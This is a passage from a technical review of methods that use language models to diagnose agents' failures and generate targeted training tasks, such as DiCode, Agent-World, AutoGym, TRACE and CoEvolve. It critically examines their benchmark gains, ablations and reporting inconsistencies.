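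After two billion steps of play, DiCode's agents averaged 48.55 points in 1,024 new Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%, and reached the second dungeon floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They beat one late-game enemy in 15% of games and another in 11%, while agents trained with the other methods almost never beat either.

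The best alternative was ordinary training in the real game with no curriculum. PLR and SFL did no better, but they could only choose among random seeds, which change a world's layout and not its rules or starting equipment. The 17% improvement therefore combines a better choice of levels with a much wider range to choose from.

Mitsides and colleagues separated these effects by removing parts of the system. When the language model wrote levels from a description of the game alone, with no parent level and no success rates, the average score fell to 41.12. This was about the same as ordinary training, so extra levels from a capable model gave little or no benefit without feedback. The result is good evidence that some form of feedback helps, but the test removed the parent level and the success rates together, so we can't tell how much the agent's record of failure contributed.

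Changing other parts of the method also lowered the average score. It fell to 42.82 when the language model could set a level's goal but not change its layout, equipment or rules, and to 45.88 and 44.38 with smaller language models. Choosing parents at random reduced the average only to 46.44, but success against the harder of the two late-game enemies fell from 11% to 0.1%.

### A model that designs its own training

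In DiCode, a large language model designs levels for a separate game-playing agent. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small language model, Qwen3-4B, designs the next stage of its own training.

The testbed, MAPF-FrozenLake, is a puzzle with several pieces on a grid with holes. The model has to write a route for every piece in a single reply. Each piece must reach its own goal without falling into a hole or colliding with another piece, and sometimes one has to wait for another to pass. A program runs eight checks on the answer and gives no credit for accuracy if any of them fails. A valid answer scores 1 if its routes are as short as possible, and longer routes lower the score to a minimum of 0.3. A separate penalty discourages long-winded replies.

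Grids range from 3×3 to 10×10. For each of the eight sizes, the model can change three numbers: the share of the 4,000 training puzzles that use that size, the fraction of cells that are holes, and the fraction of puzzles in which a piece has to wait. It can't change the reward or the test. The first of three training rounds used random settings, so the model changed the settings twice.

Before each redesign, the model receives its success rate on every grid size and a count of each kind of failure, such as collisions, falls into holes and unreadable answers. The best version of the prompt also includes general advice, earlier redesigned settings with their results, and how far training has progressed. All the training puzzles have two pieces, and the test puzzles have three, four or five. The table shows the percentage of valid answers.

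| How the training settings were chosen | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Fixed at one random choice | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Redesigned by the original, untrained model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Redesigned by the model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| As above, with full details of the training algorithm in the prompt | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

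Most of the improvement came from training on puzzles of any kind. Redesign added between 3.6 and 11.3 percentage points. The 3.6-point gain, on puzzles with five pieces, is 32 more puzzles out of 900, or about two standard errors if the two sets of results are independent.

The larger gains should also be treated with caution. The comparison used only one random choice of fixed settings, which might have been a poor one. Chen and colleagues also chose the best of six prompts by their results on the test puzzles, which tends to inflate the winning prompt's score. When that prompt also included details of the reward and training algorithm, the model produced fewer valid answers than it did with fixed settings, so the benefit of redesign depends heavily on what the model is shown.

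The paper also compares the trained model with much larger ones, which its list of contributions calls "environment designers", although in the results tables they solve the puzzles rather than design training. On the three-piece puzzles, the small trained model beat the best of them overall, Kimi-K2.5, which had no special training and gave valid answers to 46.2%. On the project's web page, *Trainee-to-Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues show the trained model solving a 10×10 puzzle with five pieces and holes in half the cells. This success is unusual, since the model gave valid answers to only 8% of the five-piece puzzles on grids of that size.

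Chen and colleagues read the model's reasoning to find out what made a redesign useful. Given only the failure counts, the model rewrote almost every setting. It added holes to small grids it had been handling well, and its success on them fell. With the best prompt, it made small changes where the counts showed a problem. In its second redesign, it raised the share of 7×7 puzzles from 15% to 17.5%, cut that of 10×10 puzzles from 5% to 3%, and left the others unchanged. The largest grids produced the most failures, but the model had classed them as still too hard to be worth much practice.

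Two additions to the prompt distracted the model. When the record of earlier settings included the random ones from the first round, the model stayed close to them as if they were recommended. When the prompt included the model's summary of its previous reasoning, the model followed that summary instead of the new failure counts. A loop that passes old diagnoses on to later rounds could have the same problem.

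However, all six prompts contained the failure counts, so the claim that good redesigns depend on evidence of failure rests on an interpretation of the model's reasoning. DiCode's test without feedback examines this claim more directly.

The model in training also designed training better than the original model did. In its first redesign, the original model dropped every grid from 7×7 upwards and devoted all the training to smaller ones. In the second, it brought the large grids back but gave each only about 9% of the training. The model in training kept all eight sizes both times. Chen and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses. Practice may instead have taught the model which puzzles are hard in general. One could test this by having it design training for a second model with different weaknesses and checking whether it changes the settings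 to suit that model.

### The step to open-ended tool use

In the grid puzzles, every weakness the designer can address already corresponds to an adjustable number. If the model struggles with waiting, the designer can ask for more puzzles that require a wait. There is no such setting for checking a passenger's membership tier before booking. A person or model has to notice the missing check in a long conversation, describe it correctly and write new tasks that require it. An error at any of these steps can misdirect training, and an experiment with 24 adjustable numbers can't measure how often that would happen.

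The methods also depend on steps that are easy only in a simulator. Selection by true regret worked in JaxNav because Rutherford and colleagues could exclude impossible levels, and SFL tried as many as 25,000 levels at a time in the grid mazes. Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic environments with pass/fail outcomes. A simulated customer who answers differently each time is not deterministic. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that DiCode, which also selects by learnability, could keep selecting tasks decided by luck.

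DEGen also requires knowing what part of the environment the agent is about to see. This is simple in a maze with a fixed field of view. It is harder when the agent has database tools, because the agent can look up any record at any time, and anything the generator creates must be consistent with everything it has already shown.

Li and colleagues similarly distinguish traditional simulators, which have a predefined set of states and actions, from the more open-ended environments in which language-model agents use tools. They note that researchers have good ways to check whether a generated environment is correct, but have done much less to measure its diversity, complexity and realism. Those qualities matter for transfer, and the tests in small worlds hardly vary them. Hand-designed mazes use the same walls and moves as the training mazes, new Craftax worlds run on the same game engine,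 and a puzzle with five pieces has the same rules as one with two. None of these agents had to apply a skill in an environment with unfamiliar tools, as an airline agent would if it moved to a library.

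## Reports of complete agent-training systems

In *Agent-World* (April 2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues at Renmin University of China and ByteDance used language models to build environments, write tasks and diagnose an agent's failures. They also tested their agents on other people's benchmarks, a harder test of transfer than any in the small simulated worlds.

### Building the environments

Dong and colleagues began with more than 2,000 themes, such as hotels, email and food delivery. They took these from companies' product documents, documentation for software tools, and descriptions of MCP servers, programs that connect language models to outside services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. For each theme, an agent searched the web for data, built a database and enlarged it over several passes. Another agent wrote tools and test cases for them. To be kept, a tool had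 to run and pass more than half of its tests. This left 1,978 environments in 20 categories, with 19,822 tools, about ten per environment.

In the hotel environment, the agent can look up a place, search for hotels nearby, read the price and cancellation terms of each room, and make a booking. The paper's appendix describes six environments in detail, and this is the only one whose tools can change stored records. The other five let an agent practise finding information, but not checking a rule before changing a record, which was the skill missing at the airline desk.

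The system has two ways to write a task. The first method links tools when one tool's output can feed into another, then takes a random walk along the links. A language model writes a request that needs the resulting sequence of calls, with an answer and a list of marking criteria. In the second method, which is suited to requests with loops and conditions, a model writes the request, a Python program that solves it and a second program that checks answers. The system then rewrites each request from either method to remove tool names and other hints. The agent gets a reward only if it meets every criterion or passes the checking program.

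A test agent attempts each task five times, and the task is kept if at least two attempts succeed. A task that this agent solves one time in ten would pass the filter only 8% of the time, so the filter should remove most very hard tasks along with the broken ones. Yet when Dong and colleagues gave the finished tasks to Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong commercial model from ByteDance, it solved most of them only once in ten attempts. Perhaps the rewriting that makes tasks harder came after the filter, and the final versions were never checked.

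### One round of the loop

The agents start as Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. Before the failure-driven training begins, they learn to imitate 40,000 trajectories from a ByteDance model, then train with GRPO on 5,000 generated tasks, making eight attempts at each.

For the testing step, the system picks five environments at random from each of the 20 categories. These 100 environments form the *arena*. Each round, the system writes new tasks and verifiers for every arena environment, so the agent can't pass by remembering earlier answers.

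The diagnosis step uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a Python interpreter and search tools. For each failed task, the model receives the request, the tool definitions, the whole conversation, the result on each marking criterion, and counts of successful and failed tool calls. It also receives error statistics for each environment and category. It is instructed to sort the failures by root cause, rank the weakest environments, and write guidelines for new tasks in each.

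Suppose the agent keeps booking hotel rooms without reading the cancellation terms. The diagnosis agent might rank the hotel environment as weak and recommend tasks in which the traveller needs a refundable room and only some rooms qualify. The system would then add more hotels and rooms to the database, write the recommended tasks, and continue training the agent by reinforcement learning.

This diagnosis differs from the one in *TRACE* in two ways that could affect its accuracy. *TRACE* compares failed trajectories with successful ones, but the diagnosis agent in Agent-World gets full records only of failures. If the agent being trained also skips the cancellation terms in most of its successful bookings, the diagnosis agent cannot detect this. Agent-World also organises its findings by environment, while *TRACE* looks for skills that are missing across many tasks. An agent that fails to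 check conditions in hotels, shops and libraries could therefore get up to three separate sets of guidelines, one for each of those environments that is in the arena.

### Results after two rounds

Dong and colleagues ran two rounds of the loop on their 14B model. They also ran it on EnvScaler-8B, from an earlier project by several of the same researchers, to see whether it would help an agent that had not started with Agent-World's training. The table gives the percentage scores reported in the paper. BFCL-V4 tests tool calls, including web search and multi-turn conversations, and the Postgres part of MCP-Mark tests work on a real database system.

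| Model and stage | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4 | MCP-Mark Postgres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World-14B before the loop | 60.2 | 52.4 | 29.5 |
| After one round | 63.5 | 54.9 | 36.3 |
| After two rounds | 65.4 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| EnvScaler-8B before the loop | 37.9 | 47.6 | 9.5 |
| After one round | 40.2 | 49.1 | 13.9 |
| After two rounds | 41.6 | 50.0 | 15.1 |

All twelve stage-to-stage changes are increases, which would be unlikely if they were only noise, particularly since Dong and colleagues averaged each score over eight runs. They also based the diagnosis on failures in the arena rather than on the benchmarks. This is an improvement on the customer-service experiment in *TRACE*, which used *τ²-Bench* for both diagnosis and testing.

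The largest gain is on Postgres, but it comes from very few tasks. *LegoEnv* (2026), which describes a later environment-building system, reports that MCP-Mark has 127 tasks over five services. Many of the published Postgres scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that this part has 21 tasks. The 14B model's gain of 8.6 points would then equal slightly less than two tasks, and its second-round gain of 1.8 points less than half a task. Repeating each test eight times reduces the effect of luck, but the tasks may still be unrepresentative of database work.

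Postgres is also the MCP-Mark service on which the 14B model scores highest, and the only one for which the paper gives scores before and after each round. The finished model scored 4.4% on GitHub, 3.6% on Notion and 4.0% on Playwright, which controls a web browser. Each of those scores amounts to about one solved task, so they don't show that the loop helped much on these services.

Most of the improvement on the other two tests came before the loop. The original Qwen3-14B scored 41.0 on BFCL-V4 and 9.5 on Postgres. Imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning raised these scores by 11.4 and 20.0 points, and the two rounds of diagnosis then added 3.4 and 8.6 points.

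### Conflicting scores on customer service

*Agent-World* reports two sets of *τ²-Bench* scores for its 14B model. The scores rise from 60.2 to 65.4 in the paper's table, but from 45.3 to 50.5 in the text beside it. The project page's copy of the table gives the lower scores of 45.3, 48.6 and 50.5. Each is exactly 14.9 points below the matching score in the paper's table, so the gains are the same. However, the main comparison of models lists the finished 14B model at 65.4 in both the paper and the project page.

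The scores for the benchmark's three parts don't resolve this. The finished model scored 74.5 in retail, 56.1 in telecoms and 52.0 in the airline environment, an average of 60.9. The published average of 65.4 is close to the average for retail and telecoms alone. The 8B model's published average of 61.8 is also close to its average for those two parts, while its three scores average 54.6. For nearly all the other models, the published figure matches the average of all three parts. The published averages for both Agent-World models therefore seem to leave out the airline score, which is the lowest of the three for each model.

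Including the airline score would change one of the paper's conclusions. Dong and colleagues report that their 8B model outperforms Qwen3-235B, a far larger model that averaged 58.5 on *τ²-Bench*. With the airline score included, the 8B model falls behind Qwen3-235B, although the 14B model stays slightly ahead. The omission doesn't explain the version that ends at 50.5, and neither does the rest of the appendix, which contains the diagnosis prompt and three example trajectories.

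Agent-World also claims in its summary that its models consistently outperform strong proprietary systems. But in the main comparison, all four proprietary models had higher average scores than both Agent-World models on all three benchmarks. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 53.1% on MCP-Mark, compared with 13.3% for the 14B Agent-World model.

In August 2026, the *Agent-World* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, had no linked models or datasets. An outside team would need the trained models to rerun the tests.

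### What else could have raised the scores

The results include no matched comparison with training on untargeted tasks, so the gains could come from the extra training or the larger databases. Dong and colleagues also don't report how many tasks or training steps each round added, so we can't estimate the size of this effect.

Their results suggest that it could be large. In a separate experiment, they increased the number of training environments for the 8B model from 0 to 1,978, and its average score on four parts of the benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. They attribute this gain to the number of environments, not to choosing environments in which the agent had failed. The improvement slowed after the first 500 environments, so adding more at random might have helped the 14B model less by the time it entered the loop. That would leave more room for targeting to help, but only a direct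 comparison could show whether it did.

The run on EnvScaler-8B is good evidence that the loop can improve a model with different training, but it doesn't fill this gap. EnvScaler-8B was trained on another generator's environments, so any tasks from Agent-World would have given it new tools and new kinds of data. Randomly chosen tasks might have helped it even more than they would have helped Agent-World's own model, which had already trained on similar tasks.

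Dong and colleagues describe the arena environments as held-out, but this can be true only until the diagnosis. The environments that the diagnosis ranks as weak are then used to generate training tasks, so a better score in them later would partly reflect practice. The arena environments may not have been held out to begin with, because the largest run in the experiment on the number of environments used all 1,978, which would leave none for a separate arena. This doesn't invalidate the benchmark results, but it makes progress in the arena an unreliable measure of transfer.

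Parts of the benchmarks may not be entirely new to the agent either. In one of the appendix's example trajectories, the agent handles a return for an online shop. The shop's tools include `find_user_id_by_name_zip` and `return_delivered_order_items`, which are also tool names in the retail part of the original *τ-bench*. The customer and order numbers also follow that benchmark's format. If the agent trained in this shop, its retail score on *τ²-Bench*, which uses the same kind of service desk, partly reflects familiarity with the tools. The example doesn't establish that the agent trained there, but a developer could check by removing the shop and training again.

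The description of the loop also varies within the paper, in ways that would matter to anyone trying to reproduce it:

- In the text, the system draws a new sample of arena environments each round. In the step-by-step algorithm, the arena is supplied at the start and stays the same. A fixed arena would have the second diagnosis examine environments in which the agent had just trained.
- In the text, training continues on "augmented data", which suggests a mixture of old and new tasks. The algorithm uses only the targeted tasks. Training on a mixture would give the agent more practice at old tasks as well, so it would be even harder to credit the gain to targeting.
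- In the text, the system enlarges a database only if a lack of variety in the data caused the weakness. The algorithm enlarges the database of every weak environment.

In either version, the diagnosis misses any weakness that doesn't show up in the 100 arena environments, and this limitation becomes a bigger problem over many rounds.

### Adjusting difficulty by success rate

Agent-World's diagnosis produces written advice. A simpler way to use failures is to adjust a task generator's settings until the agent succeeds at a suitable rate. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) built such a system at Amazon and describe it in *AutoGym*.

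The settings control how many steps of reasoning a task needs, which skills it exercises, how much information the request leaves out, and how many misleading records the environment contains. In one example, a procurement manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are meeting expectations this quarter. The agent has to find 96 deliveries spread over two pages of results and work out that 78 of them, or 81.25%, were on time. It then has to compare this rate with a 90% target in a policy table, which also contains an 85% target for a different measure. If agents pick the wrong target or read only the first page, the system generates more tasks with competing targets and long lists of results.

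To make sure a task is solvable, AutoGym specifies the solution and the marking criteria before it builds the environment. It then runs that solution on the finished database to calculate the correct answer, so a mistake in the original plan doesn't automatically end up in the answer key.

Between rounds, AutoGym calculates the agent's success rate for each type of skill. It makes tasks easier where the rate is below 0.30 and harder where it is above 0.80. It limits the size of each change, because large changes could make tasks alternate between too hard and too easy. It also checks separately for faulty verifiers and environments.

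This range is sensible for an individual task, since even at a success rate of 0.80, most groups of eight attempts include both successes and failures. But AutoGym applies the rule to averages across tasks. If an agent always solves half the tasks of some type and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 0.50, so the rule would leave the settings unchanged, even though the agent could learn nothing from any of those tasks with GRPO.

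The results show that difficulty can split roughly this way. Noronha and colleagues tested two models eight times on each task and classed a task as hard if the average score was below 0.30 and easy if it was at least 0.80. The table shows the percentage of tasks in each class.

| Set of tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: hard / medium / easy | GPT-OSS-120B: hard / medium / easy |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks written by experts | 21.5 / 12.4 / 66.1 | 40.0 / 20.0 / 40.0 |
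| AutoGym office tasks, lower settings | 10.0 / 34.7 / 55.3 | 33.4 / 40.5 / 26.1 |
| AutoGym office tasks, higher settings | 39.0 / 10.0 / 51.0 | 70.0 / 17.0 / 13.0 |
| AutoGym tasks built from GPT-OSS-120B's failures | 6.5 / 4.3 / 89.2 | 20.7 / 20.6 / 58.7 |

With the higher settings, only 10% of the tasks were of medium difficulty for Claude Opus 4.6. Its average over the whole set must still have been between 0.44 and 0.71, well inside the range in which the rule makes no change. The lower settings look better for training, although Noronha and colleagues say the higher ones bring more tasks close to the limit of the model's ability. The lower settings produced more than twice as many medium tasks for both models, a difference that a rule based on the share of medium tasks would detect.

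Noronha and colleagues chose the lower and higher settings by hand, and they report no results from running the adjustment rule over several rounds. Their comparison shows that the settings change the difficulty, but it doesn't test whether feedback from failures would lead to good settings.

The last row of the table shows their closest approach to a test of targeting. They found that GPT-OSS-120B often went wrong on dates, time zones and recurring schedules, so they generated 100 tasks about these and kept 92. Every task that was hard or medium for Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger model, was hard for GPT-OSS-120B. They take this as a sign that the tasks targeted the weakness they had diagnosed.

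The other rows make that interpretation less convincing. The share of easy tasks was 30 points lower for GPT-OSS-120B than for Claude Opus 4.6 on the targeted set. On the untargeted office tasks, the gap was 29 points with the lower settings and 38 with the higher ones, so the weaker model trailed by about as much on tasks unrelated to the diagnosis. The targeted set was also easier for it than either set of office tasks. This may be because the date tasks had simpler environments, but that difference means the figures can't show whether dates were a special weakness. A better test would be to generate similar tasks for another skill and check whether the gap between the models was smaller.

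Noronha and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 600 tasks aimed at failures to follow instructions, such as using the wrong format or writing too much. Its reward on the training tasks rose steadily over 500 steps of GRPO, so at least some of the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard to learn from. They report no test on held-out tasks and no comparison with training on untargeted tasks, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at following instructions elsewhere. They acknowledge that one small model is a limited test.

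Generating a batch of 50 tasks this way costs $100–200 and takes under an hour, while Noronha and colleagues estimate that experts would charge $500–1,000 for a single task. But random tasks from the same generator would cost just as little.

### Separating the parts of a system

Some of the benefit of a complete system may come from repairing its tasks. Before repairs, 57% of AutoGym's office tasks with the higher settings were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repairs, which also removed 70 of the 350 tasks, the figure was 39%. Faulty environments, answers or verifiers therefore caused many of the original failures. A loop that fixes such faults while targeting an agent's weaknesses could raise the agent's scores even if its diagnosis of those weaknesses were wrong.

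The diagnosis step in *LegoEnv* mainly looks for faults in the environments. The system builds environments from reusable modules, and a teacher agent attempts each new environment eight times. If every attempt fails, a diagnosis agent compares the failed trajectories with a reference solution. If it traces the problem to a module, the repair carries over to every later environment that uses that module. It may instead find a problem in the instructions for building environments, or decide that the environment is sound and keep it as a hard task. Because this step diagnoses the environment, a gain from it would not be evidence that diagnosing an agent's missing skills works.

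Other differences between systems make their results hard to compare. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a loop that diagnoses the weaknesses of an agent whose weights stay fixed, then adds components around an existing environment to change how the environment behaves. Agent-World writes new tasks and may enlarge the database, while AutoGym generates a new environment for each task. One system's larger gain could come from its diagnosis, the quality of its environments, its starting model or the amount of training.

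The Agent-World results are good evidence that language models can diagnose an agent's failures and write new training tasks in a repeated loop of testing and retraining, and that this loop can raise the agent's benchmark scores. To find out why the scores rise, Dong and colleagues could train three copies of the same 14B model for the same number of steps. The first would get new tasks from randomly chosen environments, the second would get tasks from the environments ranked as weak but without the written guidelines, and the third would get tasks from the weak environments with the guidelines. The difference between the first two copies would measure the effect of choosing weak environments, and any further gain in the third would measure the effect of the guidelines. All three would need the same filtering and repairs, and a larger test than 21 database tasks, since the differences between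 them could easily be smaller than the gains from training.

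## Matched comparisons: does the diagnosis add anything?

In a failure-driven loop, the diagnosis affects only which tasks the agent trains on. Measuring what it adds requires a matched comparison with an agent trained on new tasks that weren't chosen to target its failures. Agent-World has no such comparison, but three other projects come closer: TRACE and CoEvolve, which train agents to use tools, and SwS, which trains models in mathematics.

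Most of CoEvolve's improvement came from ordinary training on generated tasks, and about a seventh came from feedback from the agent's own attempts. TRACE's complete system outperforms untargeted training by a much larger margin, but most of that margin disappears when a single set of added weights is trained on all the diagnosed skills.

### How TRACE selects skills

From TRACE's labels of each skill as not needed, present or lacking, Kang and colleagues calculate one error rate for failed trajectories and another for successful ones:

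error rate = (trajectories in which the skill was lacking) / (trajectories that needed the skill)

The *contrastive gap* is the error rate in failures minus the error rate in successes, and *coverage* is the share of all failed trajectories in which the skill was lacking. TRACE's thresholds are 20 percentage points for the contrastive gap and 10% for coverage.

Suppose an airline agent produces 100 failed trajectories and 60 successful ones, with these labels:

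| Skill | Failures: lacking / needed | Successes: lacking / needed | Gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking conditions | 30 / 50 | 10 / 40 | 60% − 25% = 35 points | 30% |
| Working out dates | 8 / 10 | 1 / 5 | 80% − 20% = 60 points | 8% |

TRACE would keep the first skill and drop the second, working out dates. The second skill has the larger gap, but teaching it could fix at most eight of the 100 failures.

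Kang and colleagues define a skill as something that certain tasks can't be completed without, so the error rate in successes should be zero. The ten successful trajectories marked as lacking must therefore be labelling mistakes, either about whether the task needed the check or about whether the agent made it. Subtracting the error rate in successes roughly corrects for such mistakes, and it works best if the model makes them about equally often in failures.

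On *τ²-Bench*, TRACE trained the agent in four skills: checking conditions before acting, reading structured data, passing the right details to a tool, and finishing requests with several parts. In Kang and colleagues' examples, the agent misread which of several prices was for economy class, sent a refund to a gift card instead of the customer's credit card, and ended a conversation after making one of three requested changes.

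### One adapter for each skill

TRACE generates a separate training environment for each skill and trains a separate *adapter* in it. An adapter is a set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while the original weights stay fixed. If W is one of the model's weight matrices and h is its input, the adapter changes the output from Wh to

(W + BA)h

where B and A are much narrower matrices. For example, a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix contains 16 million numbers. If B and A are 64 numbers wide, they contain 512,000 between them, or 3.2% as many. Each of TRACE's adapters is about 5.3% of the size of the model.

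In the version that Kang and colleagues released in April 2026, the untrained model reads each task and picks one adapter, a step they call routing. A request to cancel a ticket might go to the adapter for checking conditions. If the request also involves reading a complicated price list, the agent has to do so without the adapter for structured data.

A later revision replaces routing with a *mixture of experts*. A trained component, the gate, picks an adapter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The agent can then use several adapters in one conversation. The gate has about 492,000 weights, far fewer than the adapters have.

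### Results in customer service

The table compares methods on the airline and retail parts of *τ²-Bench*, which together have 164 tasks. All the trained agents start from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Kang and colleagues gave the alternatives matched training budgets. The task counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Method | Uses the diagnosis? | Tasks solved | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 54 | 32.9 |
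| Imitating public agent trajectories | No | 53 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on *τ²-Bench* itself | No | 62 | 37.8 |
| General synthetic environments | No | 63 | 38.4 |
| Prompt optimisation | Yes | 65 | 39.6 |
| One adapter, one skill | Yes | 66 | 40.3 |
| One adapter, all four skills | Yes | 67 | 40.9 |
| Four adapters with routing | Yes | 77 | 47.0 |
| Four adapters with a mixture of experts | Yes | 79 | 48.2 |

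The full system's lead over prompt optimisation is therefore 12 tasks in the April version and 14 in the revision. Kang and colleagues also ran the revised system and several alternatives three times with some randomness in word choice. The full system averaged 46.1% ± 3.2 points and prompt optimisation 38.0% ± 1.7, so the lead is unlikely to come from one lucky set of attempts. But all the runs used the same 164 tasks, so the margins don't account for the possibility that these tasks happen to suit TRACE.

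Prompt optimisation is the strongest outside method in the table, but comparing against it can't show whether the diagnosis helps, because it uses the diagnosis too. Kang and colleagues gave the list of missing skills to GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. GEPA refined the skill descriptions and added them to the agent's instructions. The comparison therefore tests whether it is better to train a skill or describe it in the prompt. To measure the value of the diagnosis, they would also need to run GEPA without the list.

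The comparison with general synthetic environments is more informative. These come from Agent World Model, a project that generates environments for broad practice in using tools, without targeting any one agent's failures. An agent trained on a single diagnosed skill solved only three more tasks than one trained on these environments. Even that lead may be inflated, because Kang and colleagues describe the single-skill result as the best of the individual adapters.

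The three extra tasks could also come from familiarity with the tools. TRACE's environments keep the tools of *τ²-Bench*, while Agent World Model's environments are independent of it. An agent might solve a few more tasks just because it has practiced with the same booking tool, whatever skill the practice was meant to teach.

One adapter trained on a mixture of all four skills solved 67 tasks, four more than training on the general environments did. Four separate adapters with a gate solved 79. So nearly half of the 25-task improvement over the untrained model depends on keeping the skills separate and choosing among them well.

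The diagnosis may still have helped with those last 12 tasks. If practice at one skill interferes with another, a diagnosis that divides training into distinct skills would help. But the four adapters also give the system four times as many added weights, and the gate gets its own training. An arbitrary division of the training tasks might work nearly as well. One could test this by generating environments with the airline's tools for four randomly chosen skills, training an adapter in each, and combining them with the same kind of gate. Kang and colleagues report no such test.

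A stronger starting model, Qwen3.6-27B, showed a similar pattern with smaller differences. It solved 82 tasks without training, 88 after reinforcement learning on *τ²-Bench*, 91 with one targeted adapter and 97 with the full system.

### Tests with separate tasks

TRACE based its customer-service diagnosis on failures from *τ²-Bench* itself, and Kang and colleagues describe no separate set of tasks for the final scores. In the environment for reading structured data, the generator selected task types according to how often the agent had failed them. This fits the training closely to the test, even if the generator copied no test tasks.

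GEPA and reinforcement learning on *τ²-Bench* had a similar advantage, since both used results from the target environment. The general environments and public trajectories did not, so the overlap biases the comparisons that matter most for judging the diagnosis.

The coding experiment avoids this problem because it used separate tasks for diagnosis and training. Its test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. An agent solves a problem if its code change passes the project's tests. The agent's pass rate rose from 26.0% to 36.6% with one targeted skill and to 41.0% with the full system. SWE-RL, an untargeted reinforcement learning method for software tasks, reached 32.6%.

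The full system solved 42 more tasks than SWE-RL, and the single-skill version solved 20 more. This is better evidence than the customer-service results because the test is larger and separate from the diagnosis. But SWE-RL doesn't use TRACE's generated environments, so the difference could still come from the environments rather than the choice of skills. With Qwen3.6-27B, the full system solved only 14 more tasks than SWE-RL, and the single-skill version solved three more.

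The results on ToolSandBox, the other tool-use benchmark, are less favourable. When the agents could train for this benchmark, one targeted skill gave an average score of 0.514, compared with 0.504 for the general environments, 0.519 for reinforcement learning on ToolSandBox itself, and 0.520 for prompt optimisation. The full system did better than all of them, with 26 perfect scenarios compared with 22 for the best alternatives.

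The agent that TRACE trained for *τ²-Bench* averaged 0.482 on ToolSandBox, while one trained by reinforcement learning on *τ²-Bench* tasks averaged 0.430. Kang and colleagues conclude that targeted skills transfer better than direct training. But an agent trained in the general environments, without a diagnosis from any benchmark, scored higher than both, at 0.504. In an unfamiliar environment, broad practice did at least as well as practice on weaknesses found elsewhere.

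### How CoEvolve uses feedback

*CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly adds tasks while a single agent trains. *EvoMCP* (2026), which presents a later training system, groups CoEvolve with Agent-World as methods that adapt the training data as the agent changes. *CoEvolve* also reports results for new tasks that come from random exploration instead.

CoEvolve looks for three signals in the agent's attempts during training:

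- A *forgetting signal* means that the latest attempt at a task, or type of task, scored below 0.5 although at least one recent attempt scored 0.5 or higher.
- A *boundary signal* means that a group of attempts at the same task included both successes and failures.
- A *rare signal* means that an attempt contained a pattern of actions that makes up only a small share of all the patterns seen so far. The example threshold is 5%.

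The names suggest more precise diagnoses than the rules can provide. Suppose an agent always has a 50% chance of solving a task, and the system remembers its last five attempts. The next attempt will produce a forgetting signal with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 48%, even though the agent has forgotten nothing.

A boundary signal identifies groups with both successes and failures, which GRPO can learn from. It can flag a task that the agent solves seven times out of eight, which is barely a weakness. Rare signals don't require a failure. CoEvolve therefore uses broader feedback than TRACE, which looks specifically for skills that distinguish failures from successes.

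A larger language model, Qwen3-Max, then diagnoses each marked trajectory by summarising what went wrong or why the results varied. It uses this summary to guide its exploration of the environment, and turns what it finds into a new task with a solution. A language-model agent tries the solution in the environment, and CoEvolve adds the task to the training set if the attempt succeeds or earns some reward.

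By default, training starts with 100 generated tasks and lasts 120 steps, with new tasks every ten steps. The feedback process takes about 10–13% of the total running time, so it needs little computation compared with training.

### Dividing the gain

Yang and colleagues tested CoEvolve on AppWorld and BFCL-V3. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to use simulated apps such as email, calendars and music players. BFCL-V3 consists of conversations that require several tool calls, and one wrong call fails the whole case.

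The comparison for Qwen3-4B has four stages. The first is the model without training, and the second trains it on a fixed set of generated tasks. The third adds tasks from random exploration during training, and the fourth uses the three signals to guide that exploration. The final column shows how much of the total improvement came from each stage.

| Stage | AppWorld (%) | BFCL-V3 (%) | Average | Share of total gain |
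|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.67 | 26.50 | 21.59 | |
| Fixed generated tasks | 28.57 | 58.00 | 43.29 | 78% |
| Random exploration | 30.36 | 60.50 | 45.43 | 8% |
| Exploration guided by feedback | 35.71 | 63.00 | 49.36 | 14% |

Feedback contributed 3.93 points of the 27.77-point average gain. It accounted for 28% of the gain on AppWorld but only 7% on BFCL-V3. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers add the parts, and feedback might have helped more if there had been fewer generated tasks to start from. Still, a developer who used random exploration without feedback would have kept 86% of the average improvement.

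Training with feedback led to only a few more solved tasks than training with random exploration. The AppWorld scores are consistent with a test of 168 tasks, and the BFCL-V3 scores with one of 200. If those are the test sizes, the agent trained with feedback would have solved nine more tasks on AppWorld and five more on BFCL-V3. Yang and colleagues don't report how many tasks random exploration added to the training set, so part of this difference could come from the number of new tasks rather than from targeting the agent's failures.

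The 49.36 average also appears to combine results from two settings. A separate table lists the AppWorld score of 35.71 under generating tasks every five steps and the BFCL-V3 score of 63.00 under generating them every ten. Feedback's share of the gain is 13% if both benchmarks use ten steps, which gives an average of 49.06, and 6% if both use five, which gives 46.86.

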